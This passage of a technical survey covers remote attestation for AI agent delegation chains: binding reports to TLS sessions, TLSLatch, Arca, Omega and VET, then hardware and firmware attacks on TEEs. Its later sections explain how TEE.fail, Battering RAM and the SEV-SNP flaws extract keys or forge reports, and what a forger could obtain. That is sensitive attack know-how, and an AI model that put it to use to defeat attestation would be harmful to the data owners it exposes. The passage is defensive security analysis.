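KDF is a function that derives one value from others, and ClientHello and ServerHello are the messages in steps 1 and 2. Both messages contain new random values and key shares, so neither side can make two connections produce the same binder. Sheffer and colleagues conclude that the binder protects against relays as effectively as exported keying material does. They reject the early exporter because B contributes nothing to it and, in a handshake without a previously shared key, it contains no secret. Their critics reject it for much the same reason.

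The ESORICS work tested seven binders, but not this one. It seems able to stop relays in at least some cases, although the September draft objects that it cannot because it contains no shared secret. Suppose an attacker has B's TLS signing key, but B's TLS software runs inside the TEE and requests reports only for its own handshakes. If the attacker uses its own key share, B's report will contain a different binder and A will reject it. If the attacker forwards B's key share, the binder will match, but the attacker can't read what A sends because it doesn't know *y*.

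The argument fails if the TEE will sign any binder the host gives it. Sheffer and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen when the TLS software runs outside the TEE. They require the TEE to check that the binder contains its own public key, but this doesn't help if the private key has leaked. Moving attestation to after the handshake wouldn't help either, because the host would know the exported value and could ask the TEE to sign it. Where the TLS software runs therefore seems to matter at least as much as when it requests the report. Sheffer and colleagues say their design still needs formal validation.

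There are also practical arguments for attestation during the handshake. When TLS handles attestation, application programmers don't have to write security checks, and A knows B's condition as soon as the connection opens. With attestation after the handshake, an application might send data before attestation has succeeded. Paul Wouters asked how to prevent this at an IETF meeting in November 2025, according to the notes in IETF's *SEAT*. However, TLS has no standard way for a server to authenticate again on an open connection, so the early-attestation draft currently suggests reconnecting when A wants a new report.

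The IETF group responsible for attested TLS has not chosen between the two kinds of binding. *SEAT Architecture*, a July 2026 proposal by Ritz, Fossati and colleagues, describes both and requires that neither change how TLS derives its keys.

Vendors have mostly defended the hardware. In *TLS and TEEs*, written for the company behind Cocos AI, Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina admit that no cryptographic link joined their reports to the TLS session. But they argue that an attacker must both break the TEE's isolation to extract the signing key and intercept the connection. Their product creates a new signing key for every connection, which limits how useful a stolen key is. They planned to bind reports to the handshake, and then to explore attestation after the handshake.

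Many relay attacks require a broken machine, but a key can leak in other ways. A bug in B's program might reveal it, or someone might install it from outside the TEE. The September draft also describes a fault in AMD's Zen 5 processors, in which an instruction could report success but return numbers that weren't random enough. If a program used those numbers to make its key, an attacker might be able to guess the key even though the TEE was intact.

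Another vendor, Anjuna, recommends a different order. *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* (Van Lare, 2026), by the company's vice president of engineering, proposes attesting each machine first, giving a shared secret only to machines that pass, and building the connection from that secret. A machine without the secret can't join. But the secret still has to reach the right TEE, for instance encrypted to a key in the report, and anyone who later steals it can pose as an attested machine. Unless the company replaces the secret often, it may be more useful to a thief than a signing key that lasts for one connection.

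### How TLSLatch delays the data

TLSLatch, the system in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, offers an answer to Wouters's question. It attests during the handshake without changing the application or its TLS software:

1. The client sends its first message. A small program on the client's machine, the gate, lets it through but holds all later outgoing messages.
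2. The server answers with its key share gʸ. An observer program in the server's confidential virtual machine checks that a local connection sent this share.
3. The observer requests a report that covers a hash of gʸ, the type of key exchange and a label for the server's role.
4. The client computes the same hash from the answer it received and checks the report.
5. If the check succeeds, the gate releases the messages and stops handling the connection. If it fails, the gate drops them.

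An attacker who has stolen the server's signing key still can't read the client's data, because a report for gʸ can't be used with the attacker's own key share and the signing key doesn't reveal *y*. In some older designs, the attestation covers the same long-lived key that identifies the service, so an attacker who steals that key can read the data.

The paper proves this by hand, assuming that reports are unforgeable, that TLS is secure, that the gate works, and that the observer approves only key shares that the protected server generated and uses. The last assumption is the most demanding, because it covers the guest's operating system and TLS software as well as the observer. TLSLatch doesn't help if the attacker has the service's credential and controls a TEE that the client's policy accepts.

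The researchers tested TLSLatch on a server with Hygon's CSV, a TEE for whole virtual machines:

| Client's system | Time for a 1-kilobyte request | Extra time for 64 megabytes, compared with ordinary TLS |
|---|---|---|
| Linux | 6.09 ms | 4.6% |
| Windows | 13.04 ms | 1.7% |
| macOS | 10.53 ms | 0.4% |

For small requests, TLSLatch added 2.89 to 5.84 milliseconds. When both sides attested, a small exchange between two confidential virtual machines took 8.88 milliseconds, compared with 2.19 milliseconds for ordinary TLS.

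The delay matters more on busy servers. Creating a report takes about 3.4 milliseconds, so a server that creates them one at a time can't exceed about 300 new connections per second. With 64 requests at once, TLSLatch handled 271 per second. A batch mode, which checks many connections with one report, reached 2,894 per second, or 94% of the speed of ordinary TLS. But it took about 4.5 seconds to confirm the oldest connection in each batch, and the data had already left by then. Batching could help R find a problem afterward, but it wouldn't stop the invoices from reaching the wrong machine.

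TLSLatch works only with full TLS handshakes, so it excludes the shortcuts for resuming an earlier connection. It also doesn't attest again while a connection stays open.

### The values that C's report must cover

At 11:05, C connects to R and sends T₀, T₁ and T₂ with its query. R wants to know that C's approved program holds the key in T₂, is at the other end of this connection and is acting under this chain. C's program can put the following hash in the report's free field:

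*d* = H("client" ‖ *n* ‖ pk_C ‖ *e* ‖ H(T₂))

Here *n* is R's challenge, pk_C is C's public key and *e* is the exported value of the connection. The label "client" stops anyone from using the report in the opposite role. The processor itself adds the measurement *m*.

| Value | What it tells R | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| *m* | Which program requested the report | The host runs a different program |
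| *n* | The program produced the report after R asked | The host sends an old report |
| pk_C | The program vouches for the key that T₂ names | Another machine with the same software supplies the report |
| *e* | The report belongs to this connection | A thief with C's key relays C's report |
| H(T₂) | The report belongs to this chain | C's report for one job supports another |

R doesn't need a separate hash for each token, because T₂ contains the hash of T₁, and T₁ contains the hash of T₀. The report could also omit H(T₂) if C signs each request together with a hash of T₂, as in DPoP. This is more practical when C uses one connection for several jobs, because C then needs only one report.

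Suppose C's operator has copied C's private key and opens its own connection to R. The operator has all three tokens and passes the holder check. If R's policy requires only pk_C in the report, the operator can obtain a genuine report from the real C, and R will release the invoices. If the report must also cover *e*, C's program will supply the value for C's connection with R, which doesn't match the value for the operator's connection. This protection works only if C's program computes *e* inside the TEE and never accepts it from the host. R can't tell from the hash where *e* came from, so it has to rely on the code that *m* identifies.

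Neither formal analysis covers this case directly, because both assume that the server attests, while here C is the client. C may have an advantage, because a TLS client sends its certificate after the server has finished its part of the handshake, when both sides can already compute the key for application data. C could therefore bind its report to that key during the handshake, which the critics say a server cannot do. This design would still need to be analyzed before R relied on it.

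R also has to give up some convenience, because a stored result from the passport model can cover pk_C but can't contain a value from a connection that doesn't exist yet. Ritz and colleagues list binding such results as unfinished work. R could accept a stored result for small queries and ask for a new report before releasing anything sensitive, provided it can check the new report itself or reach a verifier.

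A load balancer causes the same problem as with mutual TLS, because *e* describes C's connection to the balancer. Either R trusts the balancer to pass on the right value, or C and R set up a second encrypted channel inside the first and bind the report to that one.

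## Attestation across several runtimes in one chain

R can ask C for a fresh report and tie it to their connection, but C is only the last of three runtimes. A's software chose B for part of the job, B's software chose C, and C will send its results back to B. R has no connection to A or B, and either may have shut down before C's query arrives.

Other parties made some of the checks that R can't make. Maya's company checked A before naming A's key in T₀, A checked B before signing T₁, and B checked C before signing T₂. If R accepts C's runtime because B accepted it, and accepts B's judgment because A accepted B, R is relying on transitive trust.

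### What R needs to know about the earlier checks

R needs to know what each check covered. If B runs in a confidential virtual machine and A checked only the machine's firmware measurement, A knows nothing about B's policy program, including whether that program checks C at all.

Every check also has to be recent, including the first. Suppose the company checked A at 9:00, A checked B at 11:00, and B checked C at 11:03. If an attacker took over A at 10:00, A's check of B is worthless, even though it is only five minutes old when C's query arrives.

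The checker also needs the right to vouch for others. T₁ lets B pass on permission to read invoices, but it doesn't authorize B to decide which software is safe enough for R's data. B might accept old firmware that R would reject.

*When Agents Handle Secrets*, the May 2026 survey from Imperial College London, lists similar conditions and calls the general problem compound attestation. Existing frameworks mostly let one verifier check one TEE, and no current TEE architecture has built-in support for passing that trust along a chain. According to the survey, nobody had proposed a complete method for a verifier to efficiently check software integrity, the origin of results, freshness, revocation and the scope of each delegation together.

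R can still use the earlier checks if it knows which programs made them:

1. The company tells R the measurement of A's policy program, and R accepts the company's word.
2. R knows from the source code that this program signs a grant only after checking the recipient's report against a list of approved measurements.
3. A's key signed T₁, so B's runtime passed that check.
4. If every program on A's list follows the same rule, B's signature on T₂ shows that C's runtime passed too.

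R has then judged C without seeing a report from any of the three. But R has to accept both A's list and the list inside every program on it. One careless entry invalidates the argument for all later runtimes. The conclusion also applies only to the moment B signed T₂, since C may have changed afterward.

### Relaying a report in Arca

An intermediary can pass on a report or pass on its own verdict. Lu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Arca*, describe a system for protected containers that does the first and offers a version of the second. On Intel SGX, one enclave runs the sensitive application, and another, the "agent enclave", communicates with the outside. This agent is ordinary software without a language model. The exchange goes as follows:

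1. The verifier sends a challenge *n* to the agent enclave, which forwards it to the application enclave.
2. The application enclave produces a report that covers H(*n* ‖ pk_app ‖ img_app), where pk_app is its public key and img_app is the hash of its container image.
3. The agent enclave relays this report, and the verifier checks it.

The verifier doesn't have to trust the agent enclave for this, because it can't alter a signed report.

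If a verifier can't deal with the application enclave directly, the agent enclave can supply its own report covering H(pk_agent ‖ pk_app ‖ img_agent ‖ img_app). Lu and colleagues call this transitive trust validation. The hash contains no challenge, so a host could present an old report. The report also shows only that the agent enclave included the application's key in the hash. The protocol's steps don't say that the agent enclave checks the application's report, so the verifier would have to confirm from the code that it does.

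Arca's versions for Intel TDX and AMD SEV have no such intermediary, and the verifier checks the virtual machine's own report. The paper's benchmarks measure computing and input/output speeds, not the overhead of either kind of attestation.

### Three designs for Maya's chain

R could receive every runtime's report, accept results that a separate attestation verifier has signed, or rely on one attested gateway that checks every hop.

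| | Every report goes to R | Signed results travel with the chain | One gateway checks every hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| What R must trust | The chip makers and R's own lists of measurements | The chip makers and the verifiers that sign the results | The chip makers and the gateway's code and lists |
| What R learns about A and B | Their chips, firmware and software | What the results state | What the gateway reports |
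| B has no TEE | R sees the gap and decides | B's result is missing or shows weaker protection | The gateway decides, and R may not find out |
| B's chip comes from another maker | R needs software and certificates for it | The verifier handles it | The gateway handles it |

In all three, someone also has to know that the measured programs are correct.

### Every report goes to R

A and B may be gone by 11:05, so R can't rely on sending them a challenge. Each can instead produce a report when it signs its token, and put a hash of that token in the report's free field:

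*d*_A = H(pk_A ‖ H(T₁))

*d*_B = H(pk_B ‖ H(T₂))

B can't produce a report containing the hash of T₂ until it has T₂'s contents, so an attacker can't reuse a report made before then. C still produces a new report for its connection with R. This design gives R the most control because R doesn't rely on anyone else's assessment of A, B or C.

It also gives R the most work, because R has to understand each chip's report format and keep up with software that several organizations update on their own schedules. The company may not want R to know which firmware its agents use. Size is a smaller problem. *Cryptographically Verifiable Inference Chain for AI Agent Computational Provenance* (Krishnan, Prasad and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for storing such evidence, puts an Intel TDX report at about 2 kilobytes. Three of them, encoded as web-safe text, would fill the usual 8-kilobyte limit for request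 headers before C added its tokens, so C would have to send them in the body of the request.

The proposal, an individual IETF draft from March 2026, stores the evidence in an append-only registry instead of in the token. The registry has an entry for each proven output, containing the agent's identity, a hash of the model's weights, a hash of the output, and a proof that the model produced that output. The token contains only a Merkle root, a single hash computed from all the entries, so changing any entry would change the root.

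The proof can be a TEE report or a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a verifier confirm a computation without seeing its private inputs. Krishnan and colleagues write that a zero-knowledge proof takes minutes to hours for each output and currently works for models of about 100 million parameters. TEE reports add only milliseconds and work for models a thousand times larger. Rotzin (2026), in *AFiR*, objects that zero-knowledge proofs are slow and TEE reports need special hardware, and proposes signed receipts that need no TEE. Rotzin has an interest in that alternative, and a signature alone can't show which program made the receipt.

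The registry solves the size problem, but it doesn't make trust transitive, because R still has to verify each entry itself. Unless R had stored the entries in advance, it would also have to fetch them and so couldn't decide offline. Krishnan and colleagues intend the entries mainly for auditors. They suggest that a service check TEE reports for financial decisions but skip such evidence for low-risk actions such as reading data. C's query only reads data, so under that scheme R would check nothing about how A or B reached their decisions. The proofs also concern the model that produced an output, while R mainly needs to know about the policy program that signed the grant. The draft expired on September 19, 2026.

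### Signed results that travel with the chain

The second design extends the passport model from RFC 9334. Before B signs T₂, it sends its report to an attestation verifier and receives a signed statement, for example that at 11:01 the key pk_B belonged to version 5 of a specific policy program in a TEE. B attaches this statement to T₂, and A does the same with T₁, so R can check both offline.

This design addresses most directly who has the right to vouch, because R keeps a list of the verifiers it accepts. If R wants protection from B's cloud provider, that provider shouldn't be on the list. In its statement, the verifier also has to specify what it checked, not just that B passed. If B has no TEE, the verifier could report one of Ganesan's lower levels of key protection, and R could then allow a small query and refuse a large one.

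For sensitive data, it is probably best for R to use signed results for A and B but get a new report from C. A signed result can't cover R's connection with C, and R needs the freshest evidence about the runtime that will receive the invoices.

### One gateway for every hop

In the third design, every delegation goes through a gateway that runs in a TEE. The gateway checks both runtimes' reports, narrows the grant and signs the new token. R checks only the gateway. The gateway is similar to the broker in *Delegation Without Trust*, except that R can verify which program it runs instead of trusting the operator. The gateway still sees who delegates what to whom, and all delegation stops if the gateway fails. A, B, C and R's organization would also have to agree on a gateway.

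Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, take this approach further in Omega, which puts many agents and their gateway into one confidential virtual machine. Omega uses three of the privilege levels that AMD's SEV-SNP provides inside such a machine:

- A small trusted monitor has the most privilege and measures the rest of the software as it starts.
- The orchestrator runs one level below. It starts agents, checks their calls against the user's policy and logs what they do.
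- The agents and the language model have the least privilege. They can't reach the network or one another except through the orchestrator.

Omega also attests the confidential NVIDIA H100 GPU that runs the model. A policy can limit which tools and agents an agent may contact, what arguments it may send, and how many calls it may make.

Attesting all of this takes time:

| Part | Time |
|---|---|
| Platform, including the GPU | 8.3 s |
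| Language model | 15.6 s |
| Agent | 1.6 s |
| Input and output of one request | about 0.2 s |

Attesting everything from scratch would take almost 26 seconds per request, so Omega uses differential attestation. The user checks the platform once, and Omega stores measurements of the model and the agent. Each later report combines the stored measurements with new hashes of the input, the policy and the result.

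Bodea and colleagues found that Omega needed about a tenth as much memory as separate confidential virtual machines and passed messages between agents three to seven times as fast. On web tasks, each turn took 5% to 20% less time than with separate confidential virtual machines, but 36% more time on average than in ordinary containers with an unprotected GPU.

These figures come from a prototype without the privilege levels or the measured startup, so it lacked the barrier meant to stop a hijacked agent from tampering with the orchestrator. The researchers estimate from a separate measurement that switching between levels would add at most 0.03% to the running time. This is plausible because each agent makes only a few calls per turn, but they haven't shown that the complete system works.

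They also analyzed the attestation protocol with Tamarin, a program for proving properties of protocols. They proved that if a user accepts the final report, a genuine Omega instance computed the result for that request, and the attacker knows neither the request nor the result. The proof assumes that the chips' own attestation works and that Omega has a secure connection to its software registry.

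If A, B and C all ran in one Omega machine, R could check a single report, and the handovers would be internal calls like those DelegateGuard monitors. This would avoid the multi-hop problem but leave it unsolved for agents at different providers, such as Maya's. The properties proved with Tamarin cover one user and one Omega instance.

### When B has no TEE

Suppose A and C run in TEEs but B runs in an ordinary container. Zhou (2026) proves the Chain Verifiability Theorem about such gaps in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*. The theorem applies to a chain v₀ → v₁ → … → vₙ, where v₀ is a person or organization and every later member is an agent that works on the previous one's output. In Maya's chain, v₀ is her company and v₁, v₂ and v₃ are A, B and C.

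An agent is verifiable if someone can confirm that its declared model produced its output. Zhou's formal definition relies on running the model again with the recorded input, but Zhou also accepts TEEs and cryptographic proofs for this purpose. The chain verifiability depth is the position of the first agent that nobody can verify:

CVD(vₙ) = min{*j* ≥ 1 : vⱼ is unverifiable}, or *n* if there is no such agent

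By the theorem, if CVD(vₙ) = *k* and *k* < *n*, then for every *i* > *k*, nobody can verify that vᵢ's output came from a legitimate computation that began at v₀. This holds even if vᵢ itself is fully verifiable. The attacker may control the network and some of the agents, but can't forge signatures, find two inputs with the same hash, or compromise the people and organizations in the chain.

For Maya's chain, where the depth is 2, the proof goes like this:

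1. B may have run a different model and sent C the instruction *o*′ instead of the correct instruction *o*.
2. C processes *o*′ correctly.
3. A check of C confirms only that its output is right for *o*′. It can't reveal that C should have received *o*.
4. The same argument applies to any agent that works on C's output.

The theorem is about where a result came from, not whether it is correct. If the job was to total 150 invoices, Maya can check the total by adding them up again, without knowing anything about B. Under the definition, the depth is *n* both when every agent is verifiable and when only the last one isn't, so a service that treated depth *n* as a pass would accept an unverifiable C.

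Zhou suggests using a human review, a TEE or a second execution of the work to restore trust after an agent like B. Repeating the work suits some models much better than others. In tests of nine models from seven providers, with the randomness setting at zero, repeated answers from Claude Haiku 4.5 matched in 98.7% of character positions on average, compared with 16.9% for Kimi K2.5.

Even with a suitable model, spot checks leave room for an attacker. If the model passes *n* independent checks, then with confidence 1 − α it would fail on at most this share of similar prompts:

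ε = 1 − α^(1/*n*)

With 50 checks and 99% confidence, the share is about 9%. This assumes that the checked prompts resemble B's real work and that nobody changes the model afterward. That rate could be enough for routine summaries, but a single bad delegation can do serious damage.

### What a compromised B can and cannot do

Some of the claims R relies on hold even if B is unattested, because R verifies the signatures and compares the limits itself. An attacker who controls B and has its key can do no more than B's own grant allows. With 1,000 rows per query and ten calls in total, that is at most 10,000 invoices, compared with 2,000 for a compromised C.

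Zhou proves a similar property called Trust Containment, meaning that each agent's limits stay within its parent's. The proof doesn't depend on verifying the agents' behavior. Zhou also compares the system with and without behavioral checks. Without them, signatures and limits still stop forged chains and excessive delegation, but the system no longer detects that someone has replaced a model.

So even without a report from B, R can calculate the most it might lose. That calculation doesn't cover secrecy, because data flows in the opposite direction from authority. C's TEE protects the invoices while C works on them, but B's operator can read whatever C sends back to B. Attesting C is therefore not enough to keep the invoices from cloud operators. B needs a TEE too, or C has to encrypt its results for Maya's company so that B can pass them on but not read them.

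### Combining hardware and cryptographic proofs

Even if B has a TEE, its language model may run on another company's servers, where B's attestation report can't cover it. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by allowing a different kind of proof for each part of an agent. An identity document lists the model and tools and specifies how to verify each one.

Their composition theorem states which attackers the whole agent can withstand. Let Adv be the set of attackers against which a proof method is sound, meaning that they can't get a false output accepted. Then

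Adv_agent = Adv_model ∩ Adv_tool 1 ∩ Adv_tool 2 ∩ …

The proof is by contradiction. If a verifier accepted a false output with a consistent record, at least one proof in that record would have to be false, but each proof method prevents that for its own set of attackers. The combined guarantee therefore holds only against attackers who belong to every set. If one tool relies on a TEE, an attacker who can break that TEE falls outside the guarantee, however strong the other proofs are.

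Grigor and colleagues use notarized TLS when the model runs on someone else's servers. The agent's host and an independent notary jointly run the client's side of the connection, which neither can complete alone. Only the host can read the messages. The notary signs a commitment to the conversation, and the host can later reveal selected parts of it. The model's provider doesn't have to change anything. The alternative is a proxy in a TEE, which is faster but reads everything it forwards.

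| Model | Direct call | TEE proxy | Notarized, first message | Notarized, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 1.97 s | 2.46 s | 6.61 s |
| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 2.29 s | 3.30 s | 7.30 s |
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 s | 0.76 s | 1.33 s | 5.94 s |

Later messages take longer because each request sends the whole conversation again.

VeriTrade, a trading agent, combines both methods. It fetches public market data through a TEE proxy and gets decisions from Claude Haiku 4.5 through notarized calls, because those calls contain secret keys and may contain private prompts. A decision took 5.8 seconds, compared with 4.2 seconds when a TEE proxy also handled the model's calls. For an agent that trades only occasionally, the extra 1.6 seconds seems worth it to keep the prompts secret.

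VET alone would not be enough for Maya's chain. It relies on an honest notary and model provider, and it doesn't guarantee freshness, so a host can present old proofs or hide unwanted outputs. It also covers only a single model that calls tools in sequence. For VET to cover A, B and C, each agent would need its own identity document, and each proof would have to include a hash of the output received from the previous agent.

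### No documented deployment across cloud providers

*When Agents Handle Secrets* suggests that no documented deployment attests every hop of a delegation chain across cloud providers. The survey found several hardware tools mature enough for limited use, but no established framework that combines them for agents. Companies may have built such systems privately or since May.

At the time of the survey, neither A2A nor MCP had a standard way to include an attestation report, so if B wants to send its report to R through C, the operators of all three runtimes have to agree on a format first. Until a common format exists, R should probably treat any runtime that supplies no evidence as compromised. For B, that means asking whether R and Maya's company could tolerate losing 10,000 invoices.

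## When keys, machines or cryptography fail

A runtime can also supply convincing but false evidence. A verifier trusts an attestation report because only a chip endorsed by its maker should hold the key that signs it. Someone who extracts that key from a single chip can forge reports. The forger fills in the measurement of A's approved policy program, adds a hash of the company's challenge and the forger's own public key, and signs the result. The report passes every check the verifier makes, even though the policy program never ran and the forger can keep the matching private key on a laptop.

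### TEE.fail and Battering RAM

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack, first disclosed in October 2025, that extracted an attestation key from an Intel server with fully up-to-date security status. The researchers attached a device to the server's memory and recorded the encrypted traffic. Current server TEEs encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, and the researchers used these repetitions to recover the key. They could then sign SGX and TDX reports for software that ran in no TEE at all. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation for confidential GPUs with evidence from a different computer.

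On AMD's Zen 5 processors, researchers took a signing key from a program inside a confidential virtual machine. A's delegation key is the same kind of key, and its theft would be as bad for Maya's company as a forged report, because the thief could sign T₁ directly.

Battering RAM, also from 2025, uses a device in the same place but interferes with memory instead of only monitoring it. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that the device makes several memory addresses point to one physical location, which lets the attacker extract secrets.

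| | TEE.fail | Battering RAM |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from AMD virtual machines | Secrets from protected memory |
| Platforms | Intel 4th and 5th generation Xeon and Xeon 6; AMD Zen 5 | Intel 3rd generation Xeon; apparently AMD SEV-SNP |
| Cost | Under $1,000 | "Low-cost", according to its developers |
| Access | Physical access and control of the operating system | Physical access |

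The price matters because an earlier estimate for this kind of equipment was about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues used second-hand parts and simple tools.

The chip makers consider physical attacks outside their threat model, the set of attacks a product is meant to stop. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same answer to a group that includes researchers behind Battering RAM. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that it can't repair the memory encryption of existing processors with a microcode update. However, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes, as an extra layer of defense, for a different flaw that also requires physical access.

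The makers' position is consistent, because they designed these processors for data centers where the operator guards the building. But the dishonest cloud operator in R's fifth question can physically open the server.

Anyone who owns one suitable machine can extract its key at home and claim to be running A's software, even if they don't work for A's cloud provider.

### The SEV-SNP flaws of 2026

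Three other attacks need only control of the host's software, not physical access. SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand an attacker with that control, so AMD can't exclude these attacks in the same way. All three target the security processor, a small processor inside the chip that sets up memory protection and attests to what is running. Each attack worked every time in its developers' tests.

*Fabricked* (2026) exploits a setup step that AMD leaves to the motherboard's firmware, which the cloud provider controls. A malicious provider can skip the step and then discard the security processor's writes, so the processor fails to switch on a protection and doesn't detect the failure.

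*BreakFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) shows that the host can use the security processor as a confused deputy, tricking it into changing certain settings that the host isn't allowed to change itself.

In *Staleus*, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) made the security processor work from outdated copies of memory. The host can then alter the protected record of a virtual machine's settings and switch on debug mode, which exposes the machine's memory.

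| Flaw | What a malicious host can do | Confirmed on | AMD's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | Read and change a virtual machine's memory; forge reports | Zen 5 | Firmware updates, including for Zen 3 and Zen 4 |
| BreakFAST | Forge reports; switch on debug mode | Zen 4 and Zen 5 | Advisory with patch information |
| Staleus | Read and change the memory of a fully attested virtual machine | Zen 4 and Zen 5 | Advisory |

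Tom's Hardware reports that Fabricked can forge attestation reports as well as expose memory. StackWarp, disclosed in January, can recover an RSA signing key from one faulty signature, and AMD had already released microcode for it (The Hacker News, 2026). Repairs can be slow to reach customers. AMD dated its own fixes for two other flaws, Mior and Skyfall, August 12, but planned to give server makers the platform firmware for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December (The Hacker News, 2026).

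Once a flaw has been fixed, a verifier can raise the minimum firmware version it accepts. This works even against someone who stole an attestation key earlier, because chips get a new attestation key with each security update, as Sakurai notes. The company should also replace any delegation key that A created before the update, since the host may have read it. TEE.fail worked on a fully updated machine, so the verifier has no safe version to require against it.

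### What a forger of A's reports could take

A forged report helps a forger when somebody is deciding whose key to name in a token. Suppose Maya's company is checking A, and a forger intercepts the exchange and replies with a forged report. The company then names the forger's key in T₀, which gives the forger A's whole grant. The forger can query R directly or delegate to anyone.

The same trick works further down the chain, when A checks B or B checks C:

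| What happens | What the forger obtains | Most invoices R could release |
|---|---|---|
| The company names the forger's key in T₀ | 5,000 rows per query until 12:00 | 50,000 |
| A names the forger's key in T₁ | 1,000 rows per query until 11:30 | 10,000 |
| B names the forger's key in T₂ | 200 rows per query until 11:10 | 2,000 |
| T₀ already names A's real key, which the forger doesn't have | Nothing | 0 |

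In the last row, the forger can produce a flawless report about A, but R still checks T₁ against the key in T₀. If the forger had also copied sk_A from A's machine, the forger could sign a new T₁ and attach a report that covers it, so asking for every runtime's report would not help R.

R can no longer rely on anything it inferred about A's policy program. The forger can sign a grant for a machine without a TEE, ignore the company's internal rules and skip the check for revocations. R's reasoning about B and C also fails if it depends on A's program having checked B. Whoever runs the forger's machine can also read the invoices.

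The limits in the tokens still hold because R enforces them without relying on the report. R refuses a T₁ that allows more rows than T₀ or expires later. The forger can't issue a new root grant without the company's private key, and the company can still revoke T₀ once it notices the problem. A service that accepted any request from an attested program, without requiring separate grants, would lack these protections.

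However, the 50,000-invoice limit applies to each root grant separately. If the company issues a new root grant for every job, the forger can apply again an hour later. The forger can also try the same forged identity on other companies that trust the same kind of chip. The company would do well to cap the number of outstanding grants.

The limit of ten calls may also fail if R protects its counter with Nimble. A forged report might get a false endorser into the group, and with enough false endorsers, the operator of R's machine could reset the count. Only the row limit and the expiry time would then still apply.

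### How TEE Anchor works

One defense against physical attacks is to check who operates a machine as well as what software it runs. Attackers can attach a device to a server they own, but can't easily attach one to a server in a well-guarded data center. Chuang and colleagues report that several services responded to their work by checking a machine's location or accepting only particular processors.

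TEE Anchor, which Sakurai published in September 2026 for the company Acompany, relies on an identification number that each processor has. The operator first registers its machines:

1. An administrator obtains the machine's report or the maker's certificate, checks it against the maker's root key, and reads the chip's number.
2. The administrator puts this number and the type of TEE into a certificate.
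3. The operator signs the certificate with its own key and publishes it.

A verifier that receives a report from A's runtime then adds a second check:

1. It verifies the report in the usual way, and stops if this fails.
2. It takes the chip's number from the verified report or the maker's certificates.
3. It verifies the operator's certificate, and can also check whether the operator has revoked it.
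4. It compares the two numbers and the two TEE types, and accepts the machine only if both match.

A forger can copy the operator's published certificate, but the stolen attestation key belongs to a chip with a different number. The forger could write a false number into the report, so the verifier has to check the number against the maker's certificate for the key that signed the report. The operator certifies the chip's number instead of its attestation key to avoid issuing a new certificate after every security update.

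Sakurai found that the extra check added 5.2 milliseconds to ordinary verification on TDX, an increase of 36%. On SGX it added 5.5 milliseconds, an increase of only 4.5%, because ordinary verification in that test used Microsoft's remote verifier and so included network delays. Registering a machine took about 6 or 7 milliseconds. The tests for Arm CCA used an emulator because no production hardware was available. Keeping the list of machines accurate is probably a bigger burden than these delays.

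Sakurai also argues that TEE Anchor would reduce diversion and relay attacks on attested TLS, but this assumes that private keys leak only through physical attacks.

### Other proofs of who operates a machine

AMD, Intel and a group of researchers have proposed other ways to provide this proof:

| Method | Who vouches for the machine | Where it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's provider-specific key (VLEK) | AMD, for a registered cloud provider | SEV-SNP | Intended for cloud providers |
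| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | SGX and TDX | Tied to Intel's software and identifiers |
| TPM-based proof (DCEA) | The cloud provider | Machines with a physical or virtual TPM | Slower, and adds the TPM's own flaws |
| TEE Anchor | Any organization | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP and CCA | Each organization must run its own certificate system |

With a VLEK, AMD gives a cloud provider its own attestation key to use in place of the chip's usual one. The key's certificate shows which provider the report came from. Intel's method is much closer to TEE Anchor, because the owner signs a statement containing the platform's identification number. It should suit a company whose agents all run on Intel machines. Maya's agents use several providers, so a method that covers every make of chip would save R some work.

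DCEA, short for Data Center Execution Assurance, links the TEE's report to a TPM that the provider has certified. Sakurai cites about 300 milliseconds for a signed statement from a virtual TPM and 550 for one from a physical chip. The TPM can also fail. Club386's *AMD just confirmed its CPUs have a TPM vulnerability* reports a flaw in widely used TPM code that could let an attacker obtain a credential for a falsified attestation key. In *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata*, AMD says it believes its firmware TPMs are affected. Sakurai has a stake in the comparison, but the objection to relying on a second device seems fair.

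The Proof of Cloud Alliance does the most to check the claim. Its members can inspect a machine in person before adding it to a shared register, and each addition needs a majority vote. This process is expensive, but it doesn't rely on the operator's word.

All the other methods still assume that the operator's own staff are trustworthy. Sakurai's threat model excludes attackers who can physically reach the operator's machines, whether through poor management or tampering before delivery. A technician who attaches a device to a registered server will still have a valid certificate for the server.

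This is considerably less protection than TEEs originally promised. Maya's company wanted protection from a dishonest cloud operator, but now has to trust that operator to guard its data centers. TEEs are still useful because, if the firmware is sound, an administrator who can only log in remotely can't read A's key, so an attack would need someone inside the data center. For grants where even that risk is too high, the company could run the policy program on its own premises.

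### What the December announcement established

An attacker who can compute a private key from the public one can sign tokens without touching any machine, so chips and guarded buildings don't prevent the attack.

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet". Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. They are in the underlying mathematics and don't affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards institute, which are designed to resist quantum computers. The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public, but they plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027.

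The US government had reacted three days earlier. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that three agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", while the National Security Agency (NSA) told the operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their migration. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes British officials who confirmed the discovery and also saw no immediate threat.

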